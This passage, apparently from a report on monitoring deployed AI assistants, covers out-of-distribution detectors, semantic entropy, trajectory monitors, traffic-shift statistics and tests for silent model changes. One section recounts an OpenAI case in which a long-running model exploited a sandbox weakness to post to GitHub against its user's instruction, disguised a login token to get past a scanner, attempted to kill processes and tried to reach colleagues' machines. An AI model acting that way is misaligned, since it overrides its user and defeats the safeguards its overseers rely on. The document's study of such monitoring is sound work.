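MOOD also includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data cut the share flagged to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged at 44.8%.

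If the city's monitor behaved the same way with Spanish, adjusting it with 20 examples would leave 114 false alarms a day among the 1,500 Spanish conversations. The examples would take a bilingual caseworker perhaps an hour. But MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so nobody knows whether the adjusted detector would still catch them.

### Whether more varied training would help

Commercial guard models learn from many more kinds of failure than MOOD's did, and this variety might by itself prepare them for new kinds. To test this, MOOD's developers trained a guard model on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six guard models, each on one of those six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. (The original training data was included every time.)

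For Gemma 2 9B, the guard model with varied training caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% for the six models together. The two approaches did equally well on sycophancy, but the varied model caught fewer jailbreaks, 61% compared with 69%. The comparison favours the six models, because each may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so varied training may help more than these figures show. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

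*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a guard model, which did about as well on three of four risk topics left out of its training as it did after training on them. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. The model reads only users' requests, however, and a harmful request on a new topic may still sound harmful. MOOD's results are probably so much worse because a false claim about a search sounds like any other polite answer.

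### Answers that vary

A language model's own uncertainty is another signal, and using it doesn't require any examples of failure. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated ten answers per question and grouped those that imply each other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, a simple version is

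$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If all ten answers give the resident 30 days, however they are worded, the entropy is 0. If six give 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 90, the entropy is 0.90, and a monitor would flag the question. This might well catch the answer about the appeal deadline, since a model that generates a made-up number may generate a different one next time. But the city would have to generate 100,000 extra answers a day.

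Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of tasks and models. A version that treated every wording as a separate answer had 0.691. The grouping can fail, as when the program counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct one.

Answers can also vary between languages. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* tested a bank-lobby assistant on 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages, by up to 9 points. The assistant answered each question only once per language, so some of the gaps may be ordinary variation between attempts. The automatic judge also labelled some of the low-scoring answers "excellent".

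### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. For example, when asked about part-time earnings ten times, the benefits assistant gives the old limit every time, so the entropy is 0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 further attempts all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures follow partly from the definition, because answers that all agree have almost no entropy, while some correct answers do vary. More worryingly, errors that varied became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors did not. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of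 the errors that larger models make.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. On 22,267 factual questions, Mistral-7B gave 97 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence before this further training and 1,366 after it. Across the assistant versions, 68.4% of these confident errors were repeated identically when the researchers sampled ten more answers.

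Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the assistant versions. The 0.51 can't hold for assistants in general, because Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 with models also trained as assistants. Huang and colleagues drew their repeated samples for the confident errors, so the 0.51 may apply only to the hardest cases.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students collected 50 model answers to each of their assigned questions. In 77% of the results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, 36% of such answers were wrong. These models are old, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. A monitor that automatically accepts consistent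 answers could let through many errors on hard questions.

### Asking a second model

A second model can catch some of these errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's activations. Adding a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on a set of science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the classifiers had been trained on trivia questions.

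*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that takes less compute because the second model only reads the first model's answer. High perplexity under the second model suggests an error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines disagreement between models with the variation within one model, which works better than using the variation alone. The combination works less well when the models have similar training data or when a question has several correct answers.

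Models from different companies can also share errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and the two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. If the city's second model learned the earnings rule from the same outdated web pages, it will assign a high probability to the old limit.

### Sequences of ordinary steps

An agent can do harm without giving a false answer. Suppose the city lets its assistant open claim files, save notes and send emails. If the assistant opens one claimant's file, saves a summary and emails it to another claimant's landlord, it has leaked private information even though each action was permitted. To catch this, a monitor has to consider the whole *trajectory*, which *TrajAD* (2026) defines as the instruction followed by the agent's reasoning, action and resulting observation at each step.

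Most guard models can't do this well. In the tests in *AgentDoG* (2026), ordinary guard models judged each turn separately, and a trajectory counted as unsafe if they flagged any turn. *PASTABench* (2026) points out that judging decisions one at a time makes it hard to detect a risk that builds up from harmless actions. False alarms also accumulate over turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of harmless 100-turn trajectories would trigger at least one.

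Pooling the steps causes other problems. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the steps and looked for unusual averages. This scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, because the ordinary steps diluted the odd one. Comparing the trajectory with the user's task raised F1 to about 0.82. That version still ignored the order of the steps, which can matter a great deal. An agent that deletes a file and then makes a backup takes the same two actions as one that makes the backup first.

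The monitor also has to act in time. *StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes between diagnosing a finished trajectory and judging the next action, given the request and everything the agent has done so far. Only judging the next action can stop the email to the landlord, but it leaves the monitor with less information. *StepGuard* also separates the presence of a risk from unsafe behaviour. An agent that finds a malicious instruction on a web page and ignores it has acted safely, so a monitor that flags every such page would raise needless alarms.

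Some newer monitors use a model's internal states. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) computes a safety score for a trajectory from these states instead of having a guard model write a label.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described problems with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, whereas this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub.

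In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token in its code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the code ran, so the whole token never appeared in the code being scanned. It wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Reading that reasoning along with the earlier blocked attempt would have given a monitor strong evidence of the evasion, which checking each piece of code for tokens did not provide.

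OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

The company's account is good evidence that tests before release can miss what a persistent agent does, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent failures of its own model. The evidence that the new monitor works is much weaker. OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations where the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions. It gives no recall or false positive rate, and no outside group checked the result. OpenAI describes the monitor's first version as deliberately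 conservative and has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less. The replays repeated known incidents, so they don't show how the monitor handles new kinds of failure.

OpenAI describes every action the safeguards missed as low in severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Both ratings seem to depend partly on the attempts having failed, and a later attempt might succeed. OpenAI says it has observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but it would not have observed any that both the monitor and the users missed.

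## Detecting a shift in the traffic as a whole

The monitors described so far examine one message, answer or trajectory at a time, so they can miss changes that are visible only across many conversations. On a normal day, about 2,000 of the city's 10,000 conversations concern part-time earnings. One Tuesday, the count rises to 2,600 because a warehouse has cut its workers' hours. Each question is ordinary, so none of them should trigger an OOD detector. But the daily count normally varies by only about 40 by chance, and the rise of 600 is 15 times that variation.

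A shift is harder to detect in a small batch. In a sample of 100 conversations, the same rise would be from 20 to 26, and chance alone moves that count by about 4. The effect of a real shift grows in proportion to the number of conversations, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

A *two-sample test* compares a reference batch with a new one. It calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability that two batches from the same source would differ at least this much. A test "at the 5% level" raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

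### Counting known groups

The simplest test compares shares. Suppose that soon after launch, 100 of the 10,000 daily conversations are in Spanish, and the next day 200 are. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two shares, $\bar p$ for their average and $n$ for the conversations per day,

$$z = \frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.01}{0.00172} = 5.8$$

The rise is 5.8 times the difference that chance typically produces between two such days. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred million comparisons.

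Suppose five people a day start using the assistant to forge letters from employers, which is 0.05% of the traffic. If a program files these conversations under "other questions in English", which gets about 1,500 a day, nobody will notice them, because chance typically changes that count by about 50 from one day to the next. Even a separate group for forged letters would hardly help, because a rise from none yesterday to five today would give a p-value of 6%, slightly too high to trigger an alarm.

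A *chi-squared test* compares the counts of many groups at once:

$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

$O$ is a group's count on one of the two days, and $E$ is the count it would have if both days had the same mix. If conversations about rent go from 4,000 to 4,100, those about earnings from 2,000 to 2,150, and all others from 4,000 to 3,750, the sum is 14.7. For three groups, any sum above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level. The groups can come from language-identification software or from a tool like Clio. DataEval recommends such counts partly because they show which group has grown, so people can act on the result directly. But the counts can't show a change inside a group, such as longer and angrier questions about rent.

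### Comparing whole messages

A classifier can find differences that nobody has named in advance. Staff take 2,000 old messages and 2,000 new ones, train the classifier on half of them to tell old from new, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should label about 1,000 of the 2,000 test messages correctly by chance. If it labels 1,080 correctly, or 54%, the result is 3.6 standard errors above chance.

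The classifier's accuracy also indicates how much the traffic has changed. If 8% of the new messages are unmistakable and the rest look exactly like old ones, the best possible classifier gets 54% right, by labelling those 8% new and everything else old. The five forged letters would raise the best possible accuracy to only 50.025%. When the classifier finds a difference, staff can read the messages it most confidently labelled new to learn what changed.

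*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no training. It starts from a similarity between two embeddings, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical messages and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the median distance between messages. The test then compares three averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

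If old messages have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, new ones 0.58 to each other, and old ones 0.55 to new ones, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To judge whether that is large, a program pools all the messages, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.4%.

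MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings, but it requires comparing every message with every other. Two full days of the city's traffic contain about 200 million pairs. Randomly sampling 1,000 messages from each day reduces this to a manageable 2 million, but sampling makes small changes harder to detect.

### From altered images to real prompts

The best-known comparison of these tests, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), used two standard sets of small images. The researchers altered these sets by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class, then tried to detect the change. Most of their methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. The method that worked best overall took the class probabilities from an existing image classifier and applied a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) to each. This test finds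 the largest gap between the shares of old and new cases that fall below the same value. The table shows how often each method detected the simulated shifts.

| Images in the new batch | KS tests on class probabilities | MMD, best version | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not run | 67% |

The averages combine obvious and faint shifts, so they don't predict the detection rate for any particular shift. With 100 images, the KS tests detected 64% of shifts that altered every image but only 25% of those that altered one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection for shifts that affect so few cases, and they leave text to future work.

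*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by date, type of user and place. Its most useful measure was MAUVE, which compares how two collections of text spread over clusters of embeddings. Values are near 1 for similar collections and near 0 for very different ones. Random splits of WildChat scored 0.96, messages from different periods averaged 0.54, and messages from different places averaged 0.05. At least one message from Paris was in French despite the English filter, so language may explain part of the low score for places. Perplexity hardly distinguished these shifts from random splits, possibly because the models were pretrained on so much varied text.

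It takes less work to monitor a number that the system already produces. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied a KS test to the scores of four safety classifiers, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. Across 800 simulated runs with five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts while raising no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 messages on average. The task was fairly easy, however, because the reference messages were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful. The preprint doesn't show that the monitor would detect a loss of accuracy.

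### Testing every day

If the city runs a test at the 5% level every day, the test will raise a false alarm on about one day in 20 when nothing has changed. The city can then expect about 18 false alarms a year, with a 79% chance of at least one in any month. Running separate tests on six groups raises the daily chance of at least one false alarm to 26%, if the tests are independent. Staff may stop investigating alarms if the first ten turn out to be false.

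Using all the data since launch doesn't solve this. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it after every observation, the chance of at least one failure soon exceeded 10%. A stricter threshold for each check restores the guarantee but delays the detection of real changes.

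Sequential methods accumulate evidence over time and allow for the repeated checks. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. One version is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which today's count exceeds its normal level. Ordinary days pull the sum back towards zero, and a lasting rise makes it climb until it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and independent days, false alarms come about every 930 days. If Spanish conversations then rise from 100 a day to 110, which is one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 days to detect the change. A test of each day alone with the same false alarm rate would take about 52.

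*Test martingales* offer a stronger guarantee. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain them as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and can't expect to gain if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

An alarm at $c = 20$ therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring continues.

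The city could bet that the share of Spanish has risen from 1% to 2%. Each Spanish conversation multiplies the wealth by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each non-Spanish conversation multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the share is still 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share is 2%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after roughly 800 conversations, or about two hours of traffic.

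Both calculations need an accurate description of normal traffic. If the usual share is actually 1.1%, the bet is no longer fair and the guarantee doesn't hold. Residents may also ask different things at weekends, so a reference taken only from weekdays could trigger alarms every weekend. Leong found that false alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless the thresholds were set using mixed traffic.

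### Which shifts do harm

A reliable alarm shows only that something has changed. *Failing Loudly* found a shift even between the official training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This had no noticeable effect on the classifier, so an alarm would not be useful. Large batches make such alarms more likely because they reveal trivial differences, so one of DataEval's drift tests calculates as if it had at most 75 cases.

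The size of a shift is also a poor guide to harm. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on one group of WildChat messages and tested them on messages from another group. A judge model compared their answers with those of models trained on the second group and picked the better one. Shifts between types of user were slightly smaller than shifts over time, with MAUVE scores of 0.61 and 0.54 (higher means more similar). Yet models trained on a different type of user lost 87% of the comparisons, while those trained on earlier messages lost 44%. Part of that gap arises because the two models in each comparison over time shared much of their training data. The paper's headline figure of a 73% average loss is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy.

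Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. Their method raises an alarm only when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the error rate in the original test, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the error rate in use, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase that the deployer will tolerate. The lower bound remains valid however often staff check it. In an experiment with blurred, shifted and scribbled-over digits, only shifting the digits sideways consistently harmed the classifier, although a person would probably find those the easiest to read.

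The method assumes nothing about the form of the shift, but the measure of error must be bounded, as a right-or-wrong mark is. Cases must also be independent, which repeated messages from one resident are not. Most importantly, someone must supply the right answer for at least some cases, though it may arrive late.

For the city, the error rate at launch was 8% on 2,000 questions, so $U_0$ is about 9.2%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm requires evidence of an error rate above 14.2%. When Spanish grows to 15% of traffic and the assistant gets 30% of Spanish answers wrong, the overall error rate rises only to 11.3%, and the test correctly raises no alarm. The shift still harms Spanish speakers, so the city has to run a separate test for each group whose service it wants to protect.

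If the error rate keeps changing, the method tracks its average since monitoring began, which can be slow to reflect a rise. After 100 days at 8%, a jump to 20% takes another 72 days to push the average above 13%. The paper describes one remedy, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms will eventually occur, and the guarantee limits only how often. For a change-detection method of this kind, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in error is larger.

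WATCH is meant to adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm only for serious ones. It ranks each new case by how badly the model predicted it, compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a bettor can't expect to profit from guessing the next one. When a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, indicates a change, WATCH starts giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. An alarm despite this weighting suggests a harmful change. If the inputs look normal when the alarm is raised, the right answers have probably changed, as they did with the earnings rule.

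On three tabular datasets in which the right answers changed, Prinster and colleagues' method detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test took 537 to 803. The results were much closer for versions of the two methods that limit only the frequency of false alarms, which took 102 to 156 and 111 to 193 cases, respectively.

WATCH needs the right answer for every case it ranks, which a benefits office can't supply 10,000 times a day. Its guarantee also holds only if new cases don't depend on the order of earlier cases, though they may depend on which cases came before. Traffic driven by a spreading rumour would break this condition, because today's questions depend on the most recent ones. The first four versions of the paper left the condition out, but Prinster and colleagues state that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

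The weighting may also work badly on text. Leong tried a similar step on the embeddings of four safety classifiers, and for three of them it failed without any warning. The program that estimated the weights could separate old from new messages perfectly, so it gave every old message the same minimal weight. Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers helped with one kind of shift, but Leong didn't test this on the others.

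### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Collecting correct answers to compare against is expensive, so several methods estimate accuracy without them. *Average thresholded confidence*, from 2022, uses a labelled test set to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of test answers above it equals the model's accuracy on that set. The city's assistant answered 92% of its test questions correctly. If 92% of those answers had a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 85% of today's answers exceed it, the estimated accuracy today is 85%.

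The *suitability filter*, published in 2025, uses confidence and related signals to estimate the chance that each answer is right. It then tests whether the average on new data is no more than a set margin below the average on the test data. The result is "yes" or "inconclusive" rather than a single estimate.

These methods assume that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy after the shift as before it. When the earnings rule changes, the assistant gives the old limit as confidently as before. If earnings questions are a fifth of the traffic and accuracy on them falls from 92% to 40%, overall accuracy falls to about 82%, but the estimate stays at 92%. No method that uses only the questions, the answers and the model's confidence can detect this, because none of the three has changed. The estimate may also fall when accuracy has not, for example if the model is less confident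 in Spanish but just as often right.

DataEval describes the same tradeoff for drift tests on confidence, which ignore many irrelevant changes but miss confident mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring without labels can offer guarantees only under calibration assumptions that are hard to check. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that an estimate based on only one source of change can be inaccurate when several changes happen at once.

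Free text adds another difficulty because a 100-word explanation has no single confidence score. A deployer could instead use semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question, but it would miss the old earnings limit because the assistant gives that limit every time.

### Marking a random sample

The alternative is to have someone who knows the rules mark a random sample of conversations. If caseworkers mark 200 a week, which takes about ten hours, they can estimate an accuracy of 92% to within about four points. After the change in the law, about 40 of the 200 would concern earnings, and 24 of those answers would be wrong instead of the usual three. The caseworkers would notice that in the first week, as long as they mark by the new rule and not the stored reference answers.

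A judge model can make those 200 marks more informative. Zhang and colleagues apply the correction used earlier for automatic grading to a continuous stream of answers, with people marking a few in every batch. The false alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the judge is, but an inaccurate judge saves people little marking.

Random marking also suits open-ended answers, because it requires only a judgement on each one. Researchers have tried most of the other methods on simpler outputs.

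| Method | Tried on | Marked answers needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample tests, Rabanser and colleagues | Images | None to detect a shift |
| MAUVE, Seegmiller and Preum | Chatbot messages and open-ended answers | None to measure a shift |
| KS test on scores, Leong | Safety classifiers | None |
| Test for harm, Podkopaev and Ramdas | Simulated data, images | Some |
| WATCH, Prinster and colleagues | Tabular data, images | One per case |
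| Judge with correction, Zhang and colleagues | Images, radio signals, a language model | A few per batch |

Seegmiller and Preum worked with stored conversations rather than a live monitor, which is typical. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated it in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals, much of it from vendors.

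A small random sample will probably miss a rare danger. A sample of 200 conversations has only a 10% chance of including any of the forged letters, and the city would have to read about 6,000 to have a 95% chance. Staff can improve the odds by also reading the conversations that an OOD detector or the old-or-new classifier ranks highest. Rabanser and colleagues used labels for such cases to judge whether a shift was harmful. The city should keep the marks from these conversations out of its accuracy estimate, because staff chose them for being unusual.

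## Detecting a change in the model behind the name

One Wednesday the benefits assistant starts giving shorter answers and leaves out the appeal deadline more often than before. Residents are asking the same things as last week, so no test on the incoming traffic raises an alarm. The staff haven't edited the assistant's instructions, and the supplier still lists the model under the same name.

The supplier may have trained the model further, which gives it new weights (the internal numbers that determine its answers). It may have compressed the weights by quantisation to save money, or edited a hidden system prompt that it places ahead of the city's instructions. It may have begun sending easy-looking questions to a smaller model. Or the software that runs the model may have developed a fault. In any of these cases, the 92% that staff measured before launch no longer applies to the service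 residents get. Asking for a dated version of the model protects the city against a planned upgrade, but not against a fault.

### Two versions of GPT-4

In the best-known study of such a change, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In the first published results, the March version labelled 97.6% of the numbers correctly and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become worse.

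All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, even if neither can do the arithmetic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version checked for divisors. In one answer, the March version correctly listed the possible divisors of 19,997 but did no division before saying that none of them worked.

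Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come mostly from a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and companies do it regularly. It can change how the model answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect behaviour to vary far more than capability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The drop is weak evidence of a loss of skill, because they drew the new numbers at random and many were easy. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. If the results on primes were unchanged, the March version got about 70% of the composites right, little better than checking only the last digit. The June version got nearly all of them right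 because it called almost everything composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of those in the range, and the March version also did badly on the rest.

The corrected figures show a real change. With the same prompt, the March version distinguished easy composites from primes, but the June version didn't, partly because it ignored the instruction to think step by step and just answered yes or no. The test can't show whether a different prompt would have restored the earlier performance.

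A product built on GPT-4 breaks whether the model has lost a skill or only changed a habit, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. New instructions may fix a changed habit but won't restore a lost skill. The distinction also matters for the design of the test. If the correct answer to all the city's daily questions is "yes, you must report it", an assistant that starts saying yes to everything will score 100%. The staff need some questions where the correct answer is yes and others where it is no, and they should record how often the assistant gives each answer.

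### The same questions every day

*ChatLog* (2023), an early example of repeated testing, put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some daily and some monthly, and stored the answers.

A much smaller set can give a quick warning. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (Koc, 2025) offers 52 easy general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and suggests blocking a software release if the model gets fewer than 95% right. That threshold allows two mistakes. But the best models score only about 90% on this set when their answers must exactly match the stored ones, so the threshold would block even them. A deployer should base the threshold on its own model's usual score. Small sets also miss moderate declines. If a model that used to get everything right drops to 95% accuracy, it still passes about half the time. Koc, who works for Comet ML, which has a product that runs such tests, presents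 the set as a first check for basic faults, not a replacement for larger benchmarks.

*GardenBench* has more questions, just over 100 in 11 groups, with tasks such as identifying birds, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps. A complete run costs less than $50. From August 17 to 31, 2026, a program sent the questions to most of the models once a night. Every model's score rose and fell slightly from day to day, often by enough to change the ranking, but no model showed a steady trend. *GardenBench* suggests that models may both improve and degrade after release.

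Chance alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right, and its results on the other 85 of the 105 questions never vary. Its score will then move by about 2 percentage points from night to night, and two nights will typically differ by about 3. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. With that much random variation in both, GPT-5.5 would score higher on more than a third of nights, even if neither model ever changed.

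DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had the largest swings, which supports this explanation. These models can't read images, so they answered only the 35 text questions. A score based on a third as many questions varies about 1.7 times as much by chance.

The developers suggest a link between GPT-5.6 Sol's dip in late July and the change OpenAI announced two days later, but they have only one score per night. The score before the dip, almost 75%, was the model's highest of the trial, and a record score is usually followed by a lower one because a record is partly luck. OpenAI also described the change as an improvement. The link is possible, but to support it the developers would need to know when the change took effect and how much the score varies when nothing has changed. They could have measured that variation by repeating runs on the same day, for another $50 or less, but they report no such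 runs. The August data can't confirm or rule out the link, because by then the developers had cut GPT-5.6 Sol to "bi-weekly" runs to save money.

Strict marking also makes a drop in score ambiguous. *GardenBench* fails a correct answer if the model adds an explanation that the question told it to leave out, as Anthropic's models often did. An update that made a model add explanations more often would therefore lower its score without reducing its ability. The June version of GPT-4 lost marks for a similar reason in the first study's programming test, which failed code if any other text surrounded it.

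### Comparing the wording

Measuring only accuracy discards most of the information in an answer. If an assistant wrote "You have 30 days to appeal" last week and "The deadline is 30 days" this week, both answers are correct, but the new wording may mean that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares wording by sending the same prompts many times to a commercial service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source.

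Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can also compare two days of traffic. As the measure of similarity between two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = y'_i\,]$$

If each word is a token, "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" match in three of four positions. Suppose that, on average, reference answers match each other in 20 of 50 positions, the service's answers match each other in 24, and a reference answer matches a service answer in 19. The statistic, before any rescaling, is 20 + 24 − 2 × 19 = 6. Random reshuffling again shows whether 6 is unusually large.

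The measure is crude, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word out of position. It still needed fewer answers than the alternatives. Checking whether whole answers are identical, for example, is of little use for long answers, because they almost never repeat exactly.

Gao and colleagues tested it with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source. They compressed or watermarked open models. Watermarking alters a model's choice of words so that a program can later recognise the text. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of these changes. It detected mild compression to 16-bit numbers much less often. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every replacement of one model with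 another, except between closely related Llama models, where it detected about three in four.

They then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Using Meta's published weights as a reference, they flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed. With a false alarm rate of 1% per service, chance alone would produce less than one failure on average. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

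A flag means only that the answers differ; they may not be worse. On programming tasks, where a program could check the results, larger differences in wording correlated moderately with larger differences in accuracy. A pass doesn't prove that the model is unmodified. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed some use of quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no audited company learned of the results before publication. The services may have changed many times since 2024.

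The city can't get the weights of a closed model, so it has no independent reference. It can instead ask the model 25 questions ten times each on launch day, store the 250 answers, and compare later answers with them. This would reveal a change since launch, but not a fault that was already there. The staff have to collect the first answers before they suspect a change, because they can't query the old model afterwards.

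### Watching one behaviour

A test that compares the wording of answers can raise an alarm over a harmless rewording. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead scores each answer for one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, and checks whether those scores have changed. The test is sequential, so staff can check the result after every answer without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

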